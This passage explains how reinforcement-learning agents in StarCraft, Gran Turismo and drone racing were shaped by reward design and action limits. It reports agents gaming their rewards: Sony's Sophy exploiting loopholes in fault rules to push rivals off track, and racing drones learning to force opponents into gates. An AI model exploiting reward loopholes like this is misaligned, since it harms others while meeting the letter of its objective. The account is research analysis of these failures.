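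TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits, told Rock Paper Shotgun about a similar change. Before the tighter cap, the agents often favoured a single type of unit and ended games with one perfectly executed attack. Soon after DeepMind introduced the cap, he saw more varied strategies.

Agents trained only to imitate people won fewer games against StarCraft's strongest standard computer opponent when they had to use the camera. Vinyals and colleagues did not report the same test for agents that had gone through reinforcement learning, so the camera's effect on the finished system is unknown.

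### Fairness rather than safety

None of these games put anyone in danger, so the limits had no harm to prevent, and they were badly suited to preventing it anyway. A safety filter checks what each proposed action would do, whereas AlphaStar's monitoring layer only counted actions. TLO saw the agent blow up its own units with an area attack, and the cap did not prevent this. Choi's thesis treats safe interfaces, which restrict how an agent may explore, as a separate line of research.

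The cap could still make a policy more cautious, because a policy trained under a limit learns the best behaviour that limit allows. In the earlier example of a fight, retreating won 55% of games and a skilled agent's attack won 70%. Suppose the attack needs 40 precise actions in five seconds and wins only 45% of games when the agent is limited to 22. A policy trained under the December 2018 cap should then learn to attack, while one trained under the final cap should learn to retreat and would look more restrained only because of its cap.

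Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that he wanted the agent to recognise when it could not control a group of units well, move them out of danger and return to them later. The agent would learn to retreat because of the limit on how fast it could act. If DeepMind relaxed that limit and resumed training, the agent could learn to attack again.

AlphaStar often acted more slowly than its cap allowed. The final version waited 370 milliseconds on average between decisions, or about 160 decisions a minute, well below the cap of 264. It was not necessarily giving up an advantage, because it had learned its timing from human games and may have had little to gain from acting faster in quiet periods. When Vinyals and colleagues matched the imitation-only agent against itself under different caps, the final cap did not reduce its performance.

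Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind has reported an agent holding back when it could have gained by acting faster. OpenAI Five had little opportunity to hold back, because the interface fixed how often its policy chose an action. AlphaStar could vary its speed, and the December 2018 version acted fastest in combat, where speed helped most.

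## What did it take to stop a racing agent from ramming its opponents?

In StarCraft and Dota 2, players are supposed to destroy their opponents' units. Racing drivers may pass and block one another, but the rules forbid them to push a rival off the track. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sony AI trained an agent to win under such rules. In October 2021, four copies of the agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, beat four of the world's best players of the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Earlier versions had crashed into opponents to get past them, and versions before those had driven too cautiously to race.

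### The reward, term by term

Sophy's reward was a weighted sum of several terms, and the researchers tuned the weights by hand.

| Term | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Progress | Adds the distance gained along the track's centre line, but nothing while the car is off course |
| Leaving the track | Subtracts the time spent off course, multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Hitting a wall | Subtracts the time in contact, multiplied by the square of the speed |
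| Tyre slip | Subtracts an amount that grows as the tyres slide sideways |
| Passing | Adds the distance gained on each nearby opponent and subtracts the distance lost |
| Any collision | Subtracts a fixed amount for contact with another car, whoever caused it |
| Rear-ending | Subtracts the square of the speed difference when the agent hits a car in front |
| Unsporting collision | Subtracts a further fixed amount when the agent was probably at fault |

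The passing term was necessary because rewarding progress alone did not make the agent race. Behind a fast opponent, it learned to follow, which kept earning reward without the risk of a serious crash. Sony therefore had to encourage attacking as well as restraint. The agent also lost reward when an opponent gained ground, which gave it a reason to defend its position and stopped it from repeatedly letting a car through and overtaking it again to collect the passing reward.

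The rear-end penalty is proportional to the square of the speed difference, so the penalty for hitting a car while driving 10 metres per second faster than it is 25 times as large as for hitting it at 2 metres per second faster.

Sony used the unsporting-collision penalty only at Sarthe, a very fast track modelled on the Le Mans circuit, where raising the penalty for any collision had made the agents very timid. The additional penalty for unsporting collisions applied when the agent rear-ended or sideswiped a car on a straight, or collided in a curve without having been hit from behind. Sony also dropped the tyre-slip term at Sarthe and made the off-course penalty proportional to speed rather than to speed squared.

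### Learning to race in traffic

Sony's learning algorithm, quantile regression soft actor-critic (QR-SAC), trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy, which chooses the steering and the throttle or brake ten times a second. The critic predicts how much reward an action will eventually bring, and training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher predicted reward. The word "soft" refers to a small bonus for varying the actions, which encourages exploration.

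Sophy's critic predicted 32 quantiles, points spread across the range of possible returns from bad to good, whereas a standard critic predicts only the expected return. This helps in traffic, where the same move may end in a clean pass or a crash. However, the actor was still trained to maximize the average return, so predicting bad outcomes did not by itself make the agent risk-averse. The main benefit Wurman and colleagues report is speed, since without the quantiles Sophy would not have beaten the best human lap at Maggiore, one of the three competition tracks.

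The researchers trained the agent in many short situations, with zero, one, two, three or seven opponents nearby. They varied the cars' positions and speeds, and added practice at crowded starts, difficult bends and slipstream passes, in which a car gains speed by following another closely, where air resistance is lower. On the Sarthe track, they also recorded the moments before the agent lost control of its car and used them as starting points for more training.

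Training Sony's racing agent only against copies of itself did not stop it from ramming opponents, because the copies all brake at about the same point. A person may brake a fraction of a second earlier, and an agent that has never encountered this will run into the back of the car. Sony therefore trained the agent against a mix of older agents and the game's slower built-in drivers.

### From too timid to too aggressive

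Sony's first agents to race skilled people received a penalty for any collision. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that these agents sometimes braked unnecessarily near other cars and gave way when opponents approached. To show the effect more clearly, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone.

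A penalty that ignores fault encourages timidity, because the agent is also penalized for other drivers' mistakes. How timid it becomes also depends on its skill. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and a collision during the attempt brings a penalty of 10. An agent that collides in 20% of its attempts loses 1 on average per attempt, so it should stay behind. With the same penalty, an agent that collides in 2% gains 0.8 and should pass. This fits Knox and colleagues' warning that a heavy collision penalty can teach an unskilled driver not to move.

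The researchers next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a program to assign blame but had too few labelled collisions. Instead, they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards, the referees who judge incidents in professional races. Every version of the rules had loopholes that let the agent hit an opponent without a penalty.

Just over a week before Sophy's first team race against top players, in July 2021, Sony tested its latest agents against skilled drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked too aggressively, and the drivers warned that stewards would disqualify the agents for this. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes the crashes as "on purpose", but the agents never earned reward for contact itself. They earned it for gaining position, and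 the loopholes let them use contact to do so without a penalty.

In the remaining week, Sony AI combined a small penalty for any collision with larger ones for clear offences, trained new agents and selected among them. The small penalty closed the loopholes because it required no judgement about fault. The larger ones could then punish the worst behaviour without making the agent avoid all contact. Sony AI says the any-collision penalty no longer made the agents timid because they had become better at driving around other cars and had trained against better opponents.

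### Why fault is hard to put into a reward

Racing stewards tolerate some accidental contact. When deciding whether to penalize a driver, they consider the context, including how the contact affected the cars. The game's contact signal to Sophy showed only that two cars had touched. A formula has to turn that signal and the cars' movements into a number within a tenth of a second, before the consequences are clear.

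Collisions caused by early braking are hard to penalise correctly. If the leading driver brakes sooner than expected and the agent hits the car from behind, the stewards will penalise the agent, even though the other driver did something unusual. Never penalising the agent for these collisions would let it follow too closely, but always penalising it would make it keep its distance and miss chances to pass.

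If such a rule wrongly excuses one kind of push, the agent can learn to push that way, because training reinforces whatever earns the most reward. When Wurman and colleagues tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers considered the resulting agents much too aggressive. Their final rules erred toward penalizing the agent too often. For example, the agent still received the unsporting-collision penalty when another car sideswiped it in a curve.

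### The July loss and the October win

Four copies of Sophy raced the same four Japanese professionals in July and October. In the first two races, points ranged from 10 for first place down to 1 for eighth. The third race, at Sarthe, counted double.

| | July 2021 | October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| First two races, Sophy–humans | 40–38 | 54–24 |
| Sarthe, Sophy–humans | 30–48 | 50–28 |
| Total, Sophy–humans | 70–86 | 104–52 |
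| Sophy's collision offences | 2 infractions, 1 warning | 2 penalties at Sarthe |
| Humans' collision offences | 1 infraction | 1 penalty, 2 warnings at Sarthe |

A steward's penalty forces a car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track for a set time. The MIT Technology Review article *Sony’s racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)* names such penalties as a key reason for the July defeat, but Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) attributes it to three other problems, all of which appeared at Sarthe.

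One agent spun off when it switched mid-corner from a fast policy for driving alone to a more cautious one for traffic. The agents also drove too slowly when an opponent was 40 to 80 metres ahead, a situation they had rarely met in training. On the last lap, an agent that had just taken second place braked when its rival attacked, and let him back through. Its training opponents had been too slow to catch up after it passed them, so it had little practice at defending.

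Hesitation therefore probably hurt Sophy's results more than aggression did. But a policy that is too timid in some situations can still be too bold in others, and Takuma Miyazono, one of the four professionals, told MIT Technology Review that the July agents had sometimes pushed the human drivers off the track in corners.

Sony had 111 days to prepare for the rematch. It replaced the two policies with one larger network, added practice at catching cars farther ahead, and trained against better-behaved opponents that could fight back. It also added tests for unnecessary slowing and braking. Peter Wurman, who managed the project, told MIT Technology Review that regular tests against top drivers helped Sony find the right balance.

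Miyazono said that by October the aggression had gone and that Sophy left just enough room for a car beside it in a corner. But the stewards penalised Sophy twice for excessive contact at Sarthe alone, which matched its total infractions in the whole July event. Two penalties are too few to show that its behaviour had not improved, and the start at Sarthe was chaotic. One Sophy car collided with a human driver in the first bends and fell to last place, but still won.

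### Changing the penalties and the opponents

Wurman and colleagues tested the collision penalties by training agents without them. Each agent raced in teams of four against copies of the October Sophy at Sarthe. The researchers counted "questionable collisions", a rough measure of contact that might earn a penalty. The agents became notably more aggressive as they removed parts of the penalty, and stewards and test drivers judged these agents much too unsportsmanlike.

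The researchers also kept the reward the same and changed the opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions and got middling scores. Wurman and colleagues call these agents too aggressive, but Sony AI says they had not met enough driving styles to know how to handle other opponents. Some of the collisions may therefore have been mistakes rather than attempts to gain an advantage. Agents that trained against accident-prone opponents learned to keep away from other cars and were uncompetitive. How aggressively an agent drives thus depends on the opponents it trained against, not only on the collision penalty.

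Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that the weights still have a strong effect in the newer game Gran Turismo 7. Experts ranked recorded races from most aggressive to most timid, and a program learned reward weights that reproduced their rankings. The researchers then trained new agents with QR-SAC and had them start last and chase 19 built-in opponents.

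| Reward | Weight on overtaking | Weight on collision penalty | Behaviour compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Aggressive | 2.7 | Near 0 | More collisions and more driving off the track, with no significant gain in finishing place |
| Timid | 0 | 2.4 | Fewer collisions and overtaking attempts, and a worse finishing place |

The agents behaved differently partly because the researchers picked the policies that best showed the intended style. Even so, the aggressive agents took more risk without finishing significantly higher, probably because contact causes spins and leaving the track slows the car. The timid agents, however, finished lower because of their caution.

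A larger reward for speed can come with fewer failures. For cars driving alone, Muslimani and colleagues replaced the default weight of 1 on progress with a learned weight of 7. The average lap time fell from 276 to 271 seconds, and the average number of unfinished laps fell from 5 to about 1.

### Restraint inside the policy

Sony's agents became fast early in the project. An agent training alone could get round the track within a few hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in Sony's comparison data. It took at least nine more days to reach its best times. A week before the July event, more than a year into the project, Sony had still not solved the problem of getting agents to behave acceptably around other cars.

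The researchers solved the problems in this order, but Sophy did not learn to race first and to be considerate later, since its training included all the situations throughout. Racing considerately also depended on skill, because an agent needed good control and experience with other drivers before it could race closely without hitting them.

People also chose which learned behaviour to keep. An agent's performance continued to vary after it had stopped improving overall, so Sony saved thousands of policies. It first filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off course, and then tested particular skills. A committee reviewed the results and videos of the policies that seemed both competitive and well behaved. The best of these raced each other and then human test drivers, whose opinions influenced the choice. Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022) notes that the races against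 people sometimes exposed agents that timidly moved aside when a driver lunged at them from a safe distance, because they had never encountered this behaviour in other agents.

Elia Kaufmann, first author of the Swift drone paper, told MIT Technology Review that human researchers still judged what counted as good etiquette. Sophy learned to meet their standard but could not judge etiquette itself.

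Once training ended, however, the restraint was part of the policy itself. Sony describes no safety filter on Sophy's commands. The agent had learned to avoid causing collisions without always keeping away from other cars. In an example Sony AI published from the October event, Sophy and an opponent drive side by side on a straight. When the researchers moved Sophy closer to the other car, the critic's rating for driving straight stayed high, but its rating for steering into the opponent dropped sharply.

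Sony's one adjustment from outside the learned policies was to switch between two of them during the October race at Sarthe. A policy that handled the crowded start well drove the first 2,100 metres, then a slightly more competitive one took over. The switch did not block any action. In a friendly rematch straight afterwards, Sony used the starting policy for the whole race, with similar results. The starting policy may have been nearly as competitive, although one race is weak evidence.

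Sophy also kept taking some unnecessary risks. Wurman and colleagues note that it would aggressively try to pass an opponent who was about to serve a penalty, whereas a person might wait for the other car to slow down.

### Sony's later agents

Sony brought Sophy to Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023 and made it a permanent feature that November. Sophy 3.0 followed in December 2025. Sony AI says it trained the later versions of Sophy used in the game to be more sportsmanlike, but does not give collision rates.

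*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025) describes a later agent that drives from camera images and information about its own car's motion. Its reward still includes two collision penalties, a fixed one for any contact and one based on the square of the speed difference. Sony and university researchers have also tried adjusting a finished Sophy policy without retraining it. Their method, Residual-MPPI, adds a planner that can make the car drive more conservatively or stay on course.

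In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could replace the experts who write reward functions. They asked it for an agent that wins races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the system wrote several reward functions, trained agents on them and selected the best agent. One of the researchers then commented on that agent's driving, and the language model used the comments to write the next reward functions.

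An agent passed if it spent no more time in contact with other cars, and no more time off the course, than the worst of five Sophy agents. All ten runs with human comments produced an agent that passed, and three of those agents also had a better average finishing place than Sophy. When a language model supplied the comments, only three runs in ten produced an agent that passed. The tests used one car, one track and the game's built-in opponents, so they do not show how these agents would behave against human opponents.

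Ma and colleagues also showed pairs of agents to ten people who knew the game and asked which better met the request. The people agreed with one another 78.5% of the time.

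## How close to their limits do racing drones fly, and how often do they crash?

Drone racing puts the kind of learned policy that Gran Turismo Sophy used on simulated cars onto real aircraft, which can break in a collision. The racers are quadcopters, small aircraft with four propellers, and they fly through a series of square gates at up to about 100 km/h. Human pilots steer them by radio, wearing goggles that show the view from an onboard camera. Two autonomous systems, Swift and MonoRace, have beaten champion pilots on physical courses. Both flew close to the limits of their hardware and crashed regularly.

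### How Swift sees and steers

Researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel built Swift and raced it in 2022 against three champions, Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper. The course had seven gates in a space of 30 × 30 × 8 metres, and a race was three 75-metre laps.

Swift's perception system estimates the drone's position, speed and orientation from camera images and a motion sensor. This estimate drifts during fast flight, partly because the images blur. A neural network therefore detects the corners of the gates in the images, and the system corrects its estimate by comparing these corners with a map of the course.

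The policy is a small neural network that receives this estimate, the positions of the next gate's four corners and its own previous command. It outputs a total thrust and three rates of rotation, the same commands a human pilot sends. A conventional flight controller turns these into motor commands.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy with a reward of four parts:

r = r(progress) + r(view) + r(smoothness) − r(crash)

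The progress term is how much closer the drone has come to the centre of the next gate since the previous step. The view term is larger when the camera points at that gate, and the smoothness term discourages fast rotation and abrupt changes of command. The crash term subtracts 5 when the drone hits a gate or leaves the permitted space, and the run then ends. The view term also makes crashes less likely, because the position estimate is more accurate when the camera can see a gate.

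The progress rewards for a lap add up to roughly the same total however fast the drone flies it. A faster drone still scores higher in training because its rewards arrive sooner, and so are discounted less, and because it covers more of the course before the simulated run reaches its time limit. The designers set the discount and the time limit, so they influenced how much crash risk a faster lap was worth.

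### What gate margin measures

A drone can often save time by flying closer to the edge of a gate, but this leaves less room for error. Kaufmann and colleagues use the distance from the gate's centre as a measure of a policy's safety. When they tuned Swift a second time on data from real flights, this distance changed by about 9 cm and the lap time by about 0.02 seconds.

Small risks at each gate add up over a race. Swift had to pass 21 gates, so if it had a 1% chance of hitting each one, independently of the others, its chance of hitting at least one would be

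1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 19%

At 0.1% per gate, the chance would be about 2%.

A drone needs less margin when its position is measured more accurately. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) describes time trials in June 2022 between another learned policy and the same three champions. The policy set the best lap times and flew closer to the edges of the gates than the pilots did. The researchers attribute this partly to a motion-capture system, whose external cameras tracked the drone almost perfectly. Swift raced without such a system, so the same margin would have been riskier for it.

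### Why Swift lost ten races

Swift won 15 of its 25 races and recorded the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human time.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Swift's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 10 |

Of Swift's ten losses in 25 races, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two came from flying too slowly. The four gate collisions amount to roughly one per 120 gates, if every gate was equally difficult and Swift hit no gates in its other races.

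The collisions with opponents are harder to interpret. Swift could not detect the other drone, so it was not deliberately pressing its opponent, but Kaufmann and colleagues do not say which drone was at fault. They also do not break down Swift's wins, so the results do not show whether the human pilots crashed more often than Swift or less often.

A crash was also likely to set Swift back more than it would a human pilot. The rules let a pilot continue after a crash if the drone could still fly, and human pilots can recover from a full-speed impact and finish the course. Swift was never trained to recover, because every simulated run ended at the first crash.

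In time trials, Swift's laps were faster on average than the champions', and its lap times varied less. The pilots decided lap by lap whether to push for speed, whereas Swift always pushed, even with a clear lead. Kaufmann and colleagues compared each contestant's fastest race and found that Swift had the highest average speed, took the shortest path and kept its motors closest to their limits.

### Why learned policies beat planned trajectories

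Before reinforcement learning, the fastest autonomous drones used optimal control, which calculates commands from a mathematical model of the aircraft. Song and colleagues compared a learned policy with two such methods. Trajectory tracking first computes the fastest possible flight, which can take hours, and then tries to keep the drone at the planned position at every moment. Contouring control also follows a planned path but adjusts its timing during the flight, balancing progress along the path against staying close to it.

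The researchers tested the three methods from 50 starting positions in both a simple simulator and a more realistic one, and then tested them on a real drone. The simple simulator used the same basic drone model as the controllers, but added delay and varied the thrust and drag.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% success | 5.14 s, 100% success |
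| Realistic simulator | 0% success | 5.34 s, 20% success | 5.26 s, 100% success |
| Real drone | 0% success | 5.54 s, 50% success | 5.35 s, 85% success |

The planned trajectory was fastest when it worked, but it used all the available thrust throughout, leaving none to correct errors. The real drone crashed immediately after launch. Earlier researchers had made the method reliable by planning with less thrust than the motors could deliver. With that margin, the drone completed every lap but took 6.12 seconds. An expert had to tune contouring control at the track, and poor settings made the drone hit gates or fly too slowly.

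Song and colleagues then asked whether reinforcement learning had won because it optimised better or because it had a better objective. They used it to train a policy to follow the planned trajectory. This policy was less accurate than the conventional controller, and both failed in the realistic simulator. When they kept the same learning algorithm but rewarded progress towards the gates instead, the policy passed every gate in both simulators. Neither policy had trained with varied physics, so the difference in results came from the objective.

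A controller that tracks a trajectory is penalised for leaving the plan, even after a disturbance has made the plan impossible to follow. A policy rewarded for progress can take a different line. The progress policy also flew closer to the centre of the gates, and its critic predicted less future reward from positions near the edges.

Those margins are a form of learned restraint, since nobody specified them, but the reward encouraged them by measuring progress towards the centre of each gate, so that an off-centre pass earned slightly less, and by subtracting 10 for a collision.

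The policy could still use the motors' full thrust. In a separate test, it flew a custom-built 0.52 kg drone that could produce thrust of 12 times its own weight, compared with about 4 times for Swift's. Over five flights of three laps each, the drone completed all 15 laps and reached 108 km/h and an acceleration of more than 12 g, at times with the throttle fully open. On one flight, an old battery lost voltage and the motors lost thrust, but the policy kept control and finished with slower laps. These flights again relied on motion capture.

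### MonoRace's six networks

The next milestone was a win by a system from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) at a competition in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* dates the win to November. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. *Science Robotics* published the work on 14 October 2026, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*.

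TU Delft points out that the Zurich researchers controlled the hardware and the course in Swift's races, whereas the organisers controlled both in Abu Dhabi. The Abu Dhabi organisers allowed one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, but no external tracking. In *On Your Own*, Bosello and colleagues (2026) also report matching professional pilots in an arena without external tracking.

MonoRace estimates its position much as Swift does, by finding gates in the camera image and comparing them with a map. However, its policy sends commands to the four motors 500 times a second without going through a conventional flight controller. In Abu Dhabi, MonoRace reached 28.23 metres per second, about 102 km/h, and its fastest run of two laps through 11 gates took 16.56 seconds.

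During the competition, the team trained six versions of the policy and named each after its fastest completion time in whole seconds, from M16 to M23. They report that the more aggressive versions flew faster but less reliably. M23, the most reliable, succeeded in 38 of its 43 flights (88.4%), while M17 succeeded in five of seven.

Those two results alone don't establish that M23 was more reliable. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 75% to 96% for M23 and 29% to 96% for M17. The team also blames most of M23's failures on development or hardware problems.

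In simulation, each of the six networks completed about 90% of 100 runs with varied physics, and M16, the fastest, completed 94%. But the simulation did not include the vision system's errors, and the team found that the simulator predicted real completion times much better than real crash rates. Much of the extra risk of flying fast may therefore have come from the sensors.

M17's two crashes support this explanation. Its manoeuvres and the drone's vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, and the faulty readings gave the policy a wrong estimate of the drone's position. The team then changed the software to use accelerations predicted by a model of the drone whenever the accelerometer's readings differed too much from the prediction. M17 had crashed in two of its four flights before this change and completed all three afterwards. Again the numbers are small, but any improvement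 came from more accurate acceleration data, since the policy had not become more cautious.

Interference from a camera cable also corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in each of ten recorded flights, two of which ended in crashes. In one flight, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable image and passed through a gate before hitting the next one. The policy receives a single estimate of the drone's state, and Bahnam and colleagues note that it acts as if this estimate were perfect.

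### How the knockout races ended

Human pilots and autonomous drones met in a knockout tournament. MonoRace flew M17 in the quarter-final and then M16, its fastest network.

| Round | MonoRace's network | MonoRace's time | Human opponent | Opponent's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | M17 | 17.18 s | Vicent | none |
| Semi-final | M16 | 16.59 s | Killian Rousseau | none |
| Final | M16 | none | Yuki | none |

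None of the human pilots finished against MonoRace, and in the final MonoRace did not finish either. Bahnam and colleagues report that MonoRace won but do not explain how the organisers decided the final. Counting four other heats, seven of 14 starts ended without a finishing time. A missing time most likely means a crash, though it could also mean a missed gate.

In the heats they finished, Rousseau and Yuki took between 19.71 and 24.07 seconds, so MonoRace was at least two and a half seconds faster than either pilot. M23, whose best time was over 23 seconds, could have lost to either of them if they had flown a good run. Any network that completed the course would have won the quarter-final and semi-final, but the team could not have known this in advance. The pilots may also have taken more risk because they were facing a faster opponent.

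A safer network might have been a better choice for the final, but one failure isn't enough to tell. MonoRace finished two of its three knockout races, and three races are far too few to estimate how often it would crash.

The time trial for autonomous drones, which M17 won, encouraged more risk than the knockout. In *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing*, Azhari, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the competition from the perspective of a rival team at the Korean university KAIST. Every team had two 15-minute slots in each phase and only its best result counted, which they say created a "high-risk, high-reward" setting with many crashes.

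A network that completes 70% of its flights would have a 97% chance of completing at least one of three attempts, which is all that a time trial requires, but only a 34% chance of finishing three knockout races in a row. A network that completes 90% of its flights would finish all three races 73% of the time.

KAIST's engineers gambled in the final of the time trial by raising their drone's planned top speed to 14 metres per second, a setting they had never tested. The drone flew its first lap a second faster than in its best run, then hit the 12th gate. It still finished third because its earlier time of 36.8 seconds counted.

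KAIST's drone followed a planned trajectory using optimal control and took more than twice as long as MonoRace. This only weakly supports Song and colleagues' findings, because the KAIST team prioritised reliability and did not push its drone to its physical limits.

### A collision with a drone it could not detect

The competition also included races with four autonomous drones on the course at once. MonoRace took off first and flew more than twice as fast as the slowest drone, so it soon came up behind the others to lap them. It could not detect other drones, and it flew into one and came third.

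Azhari and colleagues report that no team had built a system for avoiding other drones. KAIST relied on differences in speed to keep the drones apart. In one four-drone race, two drones crashed out and KAIST's came second in 37.2 seconds. In another group of four, no drone finished.

MonoRace's policy had no information about the other drone in the crash, so it could not have chosen to fly aggressively or to keep clear. Its designers had built it to fly the course alone and to race against people, and it never hit its opponent in those races. They accepted the risk of a collision when they entered it in a crowded race. More practice on an empty course would have increased that risk by making the drone faster, so that it lapped the others sooner.

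### What the designers set and what the policies learned

The team trained all six MonoRace networks with the same crash penalty of 10 but varied other settings, and the networks' best times ranged from 16 to 23 seconds. For the slower networks, the team limited the amount of progress rewarded in each step, which effectively set a maximum speed. For example, if the limit were 10 metres per second, a drone that covered 30 metres in three seconds would earn the full 30 units of reward, while one that covered the same distance in two seconds would earn only 20.

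The team also built a safety margin into the simulated gates. The real openings were 1.5 metres wide, but M22 and M23 trained with openings of 0.40 metres and the four faster networks with openings of 0.45 to 0.55 metres. The simulator therefore recorded a crash when the drone's centre was more than 20 to 28 cm from the middle of the gate, although the real edge was 75 cm away. Part of this difference allowed for the drone's width of about 30 cm, because the simulator treated the drone as a point. The rest left room for errors in control and the position estimate. Training also penalised off-centre passes to keep the drone closer to the middle.

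The networks differed in several settings at once, including how much the simulated physics varied, so it is impossible to tell how much each setting reduced speed.

Crash penalties of 5 or 10 are small compared with the reward a fast drone can collect. In Song and colleagues' reward function, a drone receives 10 for ten metres of progress, which theirs could cover in a third of a second at top speed. For Swift and MonoRace, a crash also ended the run, and losing the later reward probably discouraged crashing more than the penalty did.

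That loss also helps explain the order in which MonoRace learned. Guido de Croon, one of its developers, told Live Science that it first learned basics such as avoiding crashes and reaching the first gate, and flew faster later. Sony's Gran Turismo agent, by contrast, became fast long before its developers could stop it from ramming opponents. A car in that game can keep collecting reward after hitting a rival, but hitting the first gate ends a simulated drone's run before it can reach the second.

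The policies did not learn to avoid harms that the simulator left out. An early MonoRace policy kept switching the motors between minimum and maximum power, which overheated them. Bahnam and colleagues added a penalty for large changes in motor commands to stop this.

Within these settings, the policies learned which line to fly, when to turn and how close to pass to each gate. The engineers set the risk of each flight by choosing which network to load. They used the fastest network against the human pilots, and flew one of the safer ones around the course after a crash or repair to recalibrate the camera.

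## Can a controller learn when to take less risk?

Human drone pilots can slow down to protect a lead. Kaufmann and colleagues note that Swift, by contrast, potentially risked "too much when in the lead and too little when trailing behind". A controller can adjust its risk to the state of a race only if it can observe its opponent and its reward depends on how the opponent is doing. Swift met neither condition, but some later racing drones meet both. Other researchers have made robots more cautious by changing how much weight bad outcomes carry in their decisions.

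### Rewarding the drone that gets there first

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drone policies by racing them against each other in simulation. Each policy received the other drone's position and velocity. They gave no reward for speed or for progress towards a gate.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate while leading | 10 |
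| Passing a gate while behind | 5 |
| Completing a lap while leading | 50 |
| A crash that ends the drone's race | −2 |
| Other contact | −0.1 per step |
| Commanding fast rotation | A penalty that grows with the square of the rotation rate |

On the six-gate track, a drone earns a reward of 110 for a lap in the lead and 30 for a lap spent behind, before penalties. The penalty for crashing is only 2, so a drone that crashes mainly loses the reward it would have earned afterwards.

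This reward makes speed more valuable while the opponent is still racing. Suppose the drone completes 90% of its fast laps and 99% of its slow ones. It leads throughout 80% of the completed fast laps and 30% of the completed slow laps, and trails throughout the rest. If a crash forfeits the whole lap's reward, flying fast is worth about 85 per lap on average and flying slowly about 53. Once the opponent has crashed, any completed lap earns 110, so flying fast is worth about 99 and flying slowly about 109.

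The trained policy changed its speed in the same direction. On the six-gate track, it passed the final gate at 8.3 metres per second against a competitive opponent and at 5.4 against a crashed one. Its top speed fell from 9.9 to 8.7 metres per second and its average from 5.9 to 5.3, so it slowed down more in some parts of the course than in others.

The drone learned this restraint, since the policy and the reward were the same in both cases and nobody had told it to slow down. Pasumarti and colleagues call the behaviour risk-averse, but they do not report how often the drone crashed at each speed. Slower flight may also have reduced the penalty for fast rotation, which would favour slowing down even if crashing were impossible. A crashed opponent is also an extreme case, and the comparison does not show whether the policy would slow down when it was two seconds ahead of an opponent that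 was still flying.

### Forcing a rival into the gate

The policies also learned to block. In one race with real drones, the leader was slightly ahead and flew wide as it entered a gate. This forced its rival to the outside, and the rival hit the gate frame.

The reward penalised a drone for its own crashes and contacts but not for harming an opponent, so only the rival lost reward when it hit the frame. The leader benefited because staying in front doubled its reward for each gate and meant it could still earn the lap bonus. Pasumarti and colleagues present the manoeuvre as evidence of strategy but do not report how often blocking caused a collision, so it is unclear whether the policy had learned to make rivals crash or only to defend its position.

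Sony's penalties for Gran Turismo Sophy might not have prevented this either, because they applied when two cars touched, and a drone can force another into a gate without touching it. To discourage that, designers would have to penalise the leader for its rival's collision, and they would again have to decide who was at fault.

### Collisions and real flights

Pasumarti and colleagues published collision counts only for policies trained and flown alone. They compared the usual reward for progress towards the next gate with their own sparser reward, in 50 simulated three-lap runs on each course. Without obstacles, neither policy hit anything on the figure-of-eight track, but on the six-gate track the progress policy collided once and the sparse-reward policy 16 times.

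With obstacles on the figure-of-eight track, the progress policy had 175 collisions and completed no runs, while the sparse-reward policy had 12 collisions and completed 98% of its runs. On the six-gate track with obstacles, the progress policy had no collisions, but it never completed a lap, so this is not evidence that it flew safely. The sparse-reward policy had 69 collisions and also failed every run. These counts do not show whether competition made the drones safer, because they leave out the policy that trained against an opponent.

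The real flights are more relevant. Neither the competitive policy nor the progress policy collided in the corresponding simulations, but both collided in reality, and the competitive policy did so less often. Its average speed also changed less between simulation and reality, by 0.43 metres per second compared with the progress policy's 0.76. The researchers suggest that training against an opponent exposed the policy to more varied situations, but they did not test this explanation, and they held only three real races for each pairing.

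In those races, the competitive policy did not reliably protect a lead. It drew all three races against a policy that was trained with a progress reward and an overtaking bonus and flew poorly on real hardware. The competitive drone crashed twice while clearly ahead, and once at the start as both drones rushed for the same gate. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the crashes to the opponent's unfamiliar behaviour. Although the policy could observe its opponent, it had learned how to respond to only some kinds of opponent.

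### Drones that kept the same margins

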